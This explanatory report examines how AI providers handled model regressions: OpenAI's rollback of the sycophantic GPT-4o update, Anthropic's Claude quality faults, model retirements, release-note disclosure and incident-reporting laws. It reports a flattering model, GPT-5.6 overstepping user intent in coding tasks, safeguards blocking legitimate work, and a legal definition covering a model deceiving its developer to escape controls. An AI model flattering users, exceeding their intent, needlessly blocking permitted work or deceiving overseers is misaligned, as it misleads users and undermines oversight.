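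Anthropic also reversed the Claude Code word limit on modest evidence, a 3% drop in one evaluation. Removing the limit in the next release had little downside except longer output. The decision on reasoning effort was different because Anthropic had already measured the loss in quality from lowering it, and further tests could not settle whether that loss was worth accepting. It reversed the change when enough customers said they would rather have better answers and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

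That reversal was also more expensive, because more thinking uses more computing power per request and uses up subscribers' allowances faster. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, which kept the savings for everyone who did not change it. This was a reasonable first step for a matter of preference, but it left users to change the setting themselves. After Anthropic went back to high effort, it set the default for the newer Opus 4.7 one level higher.

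### Patching the prompt or restoring the old model

In his first public messages about GPT-4o, Altman promised some fixes immediately and others in the following days. OpenAI wrote a new system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began the full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman posted that free users already had the earlier version and that paying users would get it later, he hoped the same day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces the post.

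The advantage of a prompt patch is speed. OpenAI said it intended the new prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of the effect.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cites, argued that a prompt could not fully correct a sycophantic model. He suggested that once fine-tuning has produced the behaviour, it is in the weights and cannot be switched off like a feature. An instruction to be less flattering competes with what the model has learned about pleasing people, and it may work in short exchanges but lose its effect in long ones. OpenAI's decision to go on with the rollback fits this view, although the company may simply have wanted to be safe.

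A patch is also a new change, written in a hurry and added to one that has already gone wrong. Anthropic tested its word limit for weeks and still missed the damage, and OpenAI had a few hours for its new prompt. OpenAI knew much more about how the previous version of GPT-4o behaved, because that version had already served ChatGPT's users, probably since the update of 27 March.

Restoring the earlier version may not have removed all of the flattery. According to The Decoder, Altman blamed "the latest updates" in the plural, which suggests that the trouble may have begun before April. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced and said it was still testing further fixes.

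The two measures worked best together, since having the prompt already in place let OpenAI take about 24 hours over the rollback. OpenAI has not explained why it rolled back free users first. The free plan probably has the most users, so this order would have reached the most people soonest, but it left paying customers with the flattering model for longer.

xAI chose a third course for Grok in July 2025 when it switched the bot off, about 16 hours after the faulty update. That stops the harm completely and gives engineers time to work. It suits a bot that posts in public, where every bad answer reaches bystanders, much better than a service on which people depend for their work.

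### Acting before the cause is known

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without knowing why it flattered people, and began its full investigation afterwards. It could do so because the update was the one obvious likely cause, as the complaints had started with its release. Anthropic had a harder choice in August and September 2025, when several changes overlapped and none stood out as the likely cause.

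Anthropic's first rollback came earlier than its postmortem suggests. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic blamed a new release of its inference software and said that it had since rolled this back for Opus 4.1. The dates match those of the fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4. According to the postmortem, Anthropic identified the issue and rolled the change back on 2 September, so on 28 August it may not have known exactly what had gone wrong, or that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

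The sampling code that dropped the most probable token similarly stayed in use on Opus 3 for eight days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from Haiku 3.5. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its status page at 18:30 UTC on 12 September, and ten minutes later it announced that countermeasures were in place for every cause it had found.

Anthropic withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 "out of an abundance of caution", although it had not reproduced the bug there. The decision is easy to defend because the bug was so erratic that failing to reproduce it was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was free of it. Returning to the older code, with its workaround, also had little downside for Anthropic while engineers prepared the permanent fix.

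If a rollback does a provider one tenth as much harm as leaving a real fault in place for another week, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the change is to blame exceeds 10%. By that reasoning, Anthropic should probably have withdrawn the sampling code from all its models on 4 September, which would have ended Opus 3 users' exposure to it eight days earlier.

There are also reasons to find the cause before rolling back. A provider that reverses every suspicious change loses improvements unnecessarily, and each reversal is another change that can make the cause harder to find. If complaints fall after a rollback, the provider still does not know whether the rollback removed the fault or complaints would have fallen anyway. The faulty version also becomes harder to study once it receives no traffic, though engineers can keep a copy running on a few machines that serve no users.

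Sometimes a company can't tell which change to reverse until it finds the cause. Before Anthropic knew why Claude Code kept deleting old reasoning, it could have restored an older version of the whole program, but it had no particular reason to suspect the change of 26 March.

### Undoing everything or only one part

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it also withdrew improvements unrelated to flattery. In its release notes of 25 April, it had announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better judgement about when to save a memory. All of these changes were in one set of weights, so OpenAI could not remove the flattery and keep the improvements without training and testing another version that left out the training changes suspected of causing the flattery, which takes far longer than a day.

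Changes to settings are easier to reverse separately. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. The same update unintentionally shortened Extended thinking too. OpenAI cut Standard a little further on 3 February, and the next day it restored Extended to its former level but left the Standard and Light reductions in place. For the 25 days before the fix, subscribers who had chosen Extended to get more careful answers received less thinking than they had asked for.

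Anthropic could also have partly reversed Claude's routing fault by undoing the load-balancing change of 29 August. This would probably have returned the share of misrouted requests to near its earlier level within hours, but Anthropic had not yet connected that change with the complaints.

Anthropic repaired the routing instead of reversing the change, which was probably the only practical choice by September. Going back to the arrangement used before 5 August would presumably have meant giving up the servers for very long prompts or delaying the long-prompt feature. The company called the routing problem resolved on 9 September, nine days before the repair reached every platform.

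A partial reversal depends on a correct diagnosis. A provider that removes one line of a prompt and keeps the rest has to be right that the line caused the fault. Restoring the complete earlier version works even when the diagnosis is wrong, as long as the fault arrived with the release being reversed.

### What a rollback needs

A provider can only roll back to a version it has kept in working order. It needs the weights and the serving code, prompts and settings that ran with them, because old weights may behave differently under new code. OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that it had replaced only a few days earlier, so the code and settings around it had changed little.

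A server must stop answering requests while it replaces the new model with the old one, so the speed of a rollback also depends on how many servers the provider can spare. A hypothetical service with 1,000 servers that needs 900 of them to meet demand can convert 100 at a time. If each group takes two hours to load and check, the rollback takes 20 hours. If demand rises and the service needs 950 servers, it can convert only 50 at a time, and the rollback takes 40 hours. OpenAI has not said whether capacity limited its GPT-4o rollback.

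Software on users' own computers adds another delay. Anthropic fixed the bug that deleted reasoning in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code and removed the word limit in version 2.1.116, released on 20 April. A programmer still running an older version would have kept the fault after the date Anthropic gives for the fix.

### The rollback of 17 June 2024

A rollback can also do more damage than the fault it is meant to fix. On 17 June 2024 OpenAI found a problem in its inference engine, the software that runs its models, and rolled back to an earlier version. A ChatGPT outage followed and lasted almost two and a half hours. OpenAI (2024) does not describe the original problem or how serious it was.

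The trouble started in a part of the service that does not generate text. ChatGPT's programs publish events, which are records that notify other programs when something has happened. To write an event in the right format, they send a request to a separate program called a schema service. During the rollback they sent it unusually many requests, and it slowed down. The code that made these requests came from an outside supplier, and it made each process wait for the reply before doing anything else. Processes piled up, users' requests timed out, and ChatGPT returned error code 504.

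OpenAI rolled forward, releasing new code to correct the problem instead of rolling back a second time, and the errors stopped. Engineers then noticed that many conversations were returning empty replies that the software counted as successful. A recent code change had caused this separate fault, and OpenAI fixed it by rolling forward again.

OpenAI attributes the flood of requests to recent infrastructure changes combined with the deployment itself. Both are common hazards of rollbacks. The old version returns to an environment that has changed since it last ran, and the two may never have been tested together. A large deployment also restarts many programs at about the same time, and each may need to fetch information that its predecessor already had. OpenAI's fixes, which stopped the processes from waiting idly and made the schema service cache its responses, fit this explanation.

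OpenAI also promised to make its test environment more like the live one, to roll back updates faster and to add an alarm for ChatGPT replies that are shorter than usual. The alarm is the most relevant to drops in quality, because software that counts only errors would have missed the empty replies.

In April 2025, OpenAI took a day over the GPT-4o rollback to avoid introducing new problems. It has not linked that caution to the failure of June 2024, but comparing the two incidents favours the slower approach. The extra day of flattery harmed some users. A one-hour rollback would have shortened their exposure but risked another outage.

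### When withdrawing a model harms its users

Users adapt to a model, so removing it can feel to them like any other regression. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that thousands of users were said to have objected, some because they found GPT-5's answers worse. By 13 August, Altman had announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

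In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers said they needed more time to move their work to another model, especially for generating creative ideas. They also said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing its users.

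In April 2025 users objected to a version that flattered them too much, and in August users objected to losing the warmth of the version that OpenAI had restored. The April update had been in ChatGPT for less than a week when OpenAI withdrew it, so few people could have come to depend on it, whereas GPT-4o had been there for 15 months by August. This is another reason to reverse a bad update quickly, before more users build habits around it.

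OpenAI said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Subscribers had 15 days' warning, which barely qualifies as "plenty of notice". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users or organisations set up for a particular purpose.

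OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's use among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers and the 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, it would correspond to 2% of those who had the option. The figure also doesn't measure how much this small group, who had gone to the trouble of picking an older model from a menu, would lose by switching.

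OpenAI's notice periods have varied since then. In May 2026 it gave users of its o3 model 90 days' notice and users of GPT-4.5 30 days. In November it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, less than six months after GPT-5.6 Sol arrived there. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who called it the last great model for writing or the only one usable for cybersecurity research, and one who planned to cancel a Pro subscription. These users were upset enough to post, so their reactions do not show how many others would notice the difference.

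OpenAI said it would generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power so that more people could use the newer ones. Servers that run an old model for a small group of loyal users are unavailable to newer models, as are spare machines that a provider holds ready for a rollback. Under this rule, subscribers who dislike the newest generation can still use the previous one, but anyone who relies on GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT has to find a replacement by 23 December.

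## Telling users what changed and answering for harm

OpenAI usually warns users weeks before it retires a model from ChatGPT, but when it changes a model and keeps the name, users get at most a few lines on a web page, often on the day of the change. Release notes list planned changes, a status page tracks incidents as they happen, and system-card addenda and postmortems give more detail.

Status pages mainly record failed requests, which users easily confuse with bad answers. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's status page listed higher error rates for Opus 4.7 on four days between 4 and 14 May 2026, and for several models on 15 May. Anthropic had fixed the last of the Claude Code faults on 20 April, but people kept complaining that the model had become worse. A programmer who has requests fail one day and gets buggy code the next may well think the same decline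 caused both.

### OpenAI's promise to announce small updates

OpenAI told users very little in its early notes on small updates. In August 2024 it opened its entry on a new version of GPT-4o with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", apparently as a joke. It wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. In November 2024 it reported a change to GPT-4o mini in a single sentence.

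The note of 25 April 2025 on the sycophantic update mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. On 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its notes had lacked detail. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

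The table compares that promise with what OpenAI did in 2026. OpenAI keeps separate notes for its models and for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Change | Date | Where OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, less thinking time | 10 January | Model notes, 4 February |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, new system prompt | 22 January | Model notes, same day |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, calmer tone | 10 February | Model notes, same day |
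| GPT-5.3 Instant, fewer teasing phrases | 16 March | Model notes, same day |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, easier to read | 28 May | Model notes, same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, shorter context window | By 13 July | Post on X, in neither set of notes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, more focused answers | 6 August | ChatGPT notes |
| GPT-6 Pro, faster responses | 16 October | ChatGPT notes |
| GPT-6 Luna, shorter and less flattering answers | 29 October | System card addendum, but not in the ChatGPT notes a day later |

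OpenAI has largely kept its promise for planned changes of style, even ones as small as removing phrases like "You'll never believe…". It has done worse with settings that affect how much computing power an answer uses. For example, it disclosed January's accidental cut to Extended thinking only when it restored the setting. OpenAI may not regard changes to thinking time or Codex's context window as updates to a model in ChatGPT, in which case its promise does not cover them, but users can notice the effects of both.

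The company has mostly not kept the second half of the promise. Its 2026 notes on small updates describe improvements and almost never mention anything the model does worse. Users have to look for the drawbacks in the system card. There, for example, OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it still rarely does.

Users also have to know where to look for changes. As of late August, OpenAI's model notes had no entries dated between 9 July and 18 August, so someone who followed only that page would have missed the 6 August change to Sol. On 30 October, OpenAI's ChatGPT notes listed a larger usage allowance for subscribers twice but had no entry for the Luna update that free users had received the day before.

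System cards are also hard to compare over time. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that it is "continually iterating" on its models and that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. If a model's score changes from one card to the next, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the test.

Anthropic took a different approach after the Claude Code faults. It set up an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions, and promised to post the same updates in central threads on GitHub. These posts reach programmers who already follow the company, but someone who uses Claude Cowork for office work is much less likely to see them.

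### Do providers weaken their models on purpose?

Users have often accused providers of quietly weakening models to save computing power. Providers do have a financial incentive to do so, because a model costs less to run when it does less reasoning or processes less of a conversation, while subscribers pay the same monthly price.

Anthropic has twice denied deliberately making its models worse. In September 2025, it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and blamed infrastructure bugs alone (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

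Anthropic's April denial can be literally true, because lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March left the model itself unchanged. But a programmer who never opened the settings still got worse help because of a decision Anthropic had made deliberately, though openly.

The bug that kept deleting Claude's old reasoning is the best evidence that Anthropic wasn't secretly weakening the model to save money, because the bug made the affected sessions more expensive to run.

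### The GPT-5.6 Sol complaints of July 2026

OpenAI began giving GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT's paying users on 9 July 2026, together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work reached 6 million active users within 48 hours. Some users complained that their allowance ran out far too quickly. *OpenAI 一夜重置全员额度，800 万开发者集体「续命」*, from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, describes developers who used up a five-hour quota in two minutes when Sol ran several agents at once.

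Others reported that OpenAI had lowered Sol's hidden reasoning budget, the amount of thinking the model can do before it answers. In his public statements for OpenAI at the time, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, neither confirmed nor ruled this out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch* quotes a statement in which Sottiaux admitted mistakes in the launch and named four problem areas. One was that users could too easily select the most expensive settings without seeing clearly how these would affect their limits. OpenAI also had to explain that it was not discontinuing Codex, after the Codex desktop app displayed a message saying it was now the ChatGPT app.

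On 12 July, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use less of people's allowance. He said that OpenAI would measure the exact effect and share it. He did not say that Sol would think less or that its answers would stay the same. OpenAI's release notes do not mention these changes.

A company can make a model cheaper to run without making its answers worse. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.6's efficiency to better load balancing, caching and kernels, which need not affect the text if the code is correct. It also credits a harness that handles long contexts, tool calls and repeated work more efficiently, and training that rewards the model for completing tasks more directly. These changes can affect the answers because the model reads or writes different text. Leiphone reports that OpenAI's changes on 14 July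 made Sol use fewer tokens. The tokens removed may have been wasted repetition or useful reasoning. OpenAI could settle this by publishing Sol's scores and token counts on the same tasks before and after the change.

OpenAI did announce that it had reduced how much of a conversation Sol could use in Codex, but only on social media. At launch, the context window was 372,000 tokens, of which Codex used 95%, or 353,400. OpenAI then returned the window to 272,000 tokens, which left 258,400 usable, about 27% fewer. Users who asked OpenAI to restore the longer window quote a 13 July post in which Sottiaux said that the longer window had charged subscribers for more usage than OpenAI intended, and that the company would bring it back in the coming days. Users were still asking for it in early August.

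With the smaller window, Codex has to shorten a long conversation earlier, and the model may lose instructions or details from the start. Users reported this, but without a controlled comparison. The smaller window is the strongest evidence for the users' side in July, because OpenAI confirmed the change. OpenAI said it made the change to use less of subscribers' allowances, but this also saves OpenAI computing power, so outsiders can't separate the two motives.

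Longer waits are weaker evidence of reduced reasoning. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that between 12 and 19 July the average Codex request to Sol went from 17.95 seconds at the start to 59.26 seconds at the peak. The slowest tenth of requests went from at least 33 seconds to at least 154. Vaughan, who writes a personal blog about Codex, attributes the delays and the smaller window to the same cause. The delays are consistent with a shortage of capacity, and Leiphone reports that Sam Altman had warned of short-term fluctuations. Less reasoning would normally make requests faster, so the delays do not show that OpenAI had reduced it.

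### The GPT-6 Astra complaints of September 2026

Users made similar complaints about GPT-6 Astra after its launch on 3 September. In its ChatGPT notes for September and October, OpenAI did not acknowledge any drop in Astra's quality or any cut in its thinking time. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because OpenAI had also left July's reduction in context out of those notes.

OpenAI did announce new safety monitoring that could make Astra seem worse. The monitor looks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions, and it can pause or stop a conversation until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI had reported a similar trade-off for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models but sometimes interfere with legitimate work. When that happens in ChatGPT or Codex, users can retry the request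 on a less capable model. Users have good reason to be dissatisfied when a task stops halfway or continues on a weaker model, but this can happen without any change to the underlying model.

Providers can also save computing power openly, by lowering limits or charging more. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan with a faster version of Astra and told some $200-a-month subscribers that their allowance would shrink. A month later it cancelled that reduction. The episode suggests that a provider might prefer a hidden saving because subscribers can see a smaller allowance and object to it. But OpenAI was willing to ration Astra openly, at least at first. Neither point establishes what happened inside the model, and outside audits of an API would not establish this for ChatGPT or Codex.

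### What users received

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers. This was a fitting remedy for the bug that had drained allowances, but it was not proportional to the harm. Someone who had used 90% of their allowance got back nine times as much as someone who had used 10%, whichever of them the bug had affected. Subscribers who had run out in March and cancelled got nothing, and neither did developers who use the Claude Agent SDK and pay for each token. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention refunds.

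OpenAI also reset everyone's usage several times in July 2026 and temporarily lifted its five-hour limit. Leiphone reported that the company tied the resets to milestones such as 8 million active users, and that Anthropic was extending its own offers to developers at the same time. These measures were therefore at least as much promotion as compensation, although they helped people whose quotas had run out after the launch. The timing of the resets annoyed some users, including a developer who complained that he had just used a saved-up reset, a voucher that refills the allowance on demand, when OpenAI refilled everyone's for free.

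### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

Some people have sued over much more serious harm. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in ways that encouraged emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing before releasing it in May 2024. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that Adam misused ChatGPT. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

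Seven more lawsuits followed in California courts in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The four deaths happened between June and August 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. All eight lawsuits are therefore mainly about how the ordinary versions of GPT-4o behaved over months of use.

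Plaintiffs could still cite OpenAI's own account of the April incident as evidence that the company knew sycophancy was dangerous and did not check for it. A lawsuit based on the update itself would be harder to win, because the plaintiff would have to show that they received the faulty version during the few days it was live and that its answers caused harm the earlier version would not have.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

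The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, so it did not cover the GPT-4o update. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets reporting deadlines, including ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

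Under this definition, a company would not have to report flattery, forgetfulness in coding sessions or Thai characters in English replies, however many users they affected. It would have to report a sycophantic update if, for example, the model praised a patient for stopping necessary medication and the patient became seriously ill. But the company would first have to learn of the case and connect it with its model, which is difficult during a regression because the company may not yet know that anything has changed.

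California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyberattacks. A sycophantic update would almost certainly fall outside this definition of a critical safety incident, even if it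 contributed to someone's death.

The same law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They do not have to disclose whether the new version flatters people more or makes more factual errors. Changing a system prompt or default setting would probably not count as a substantial modification.
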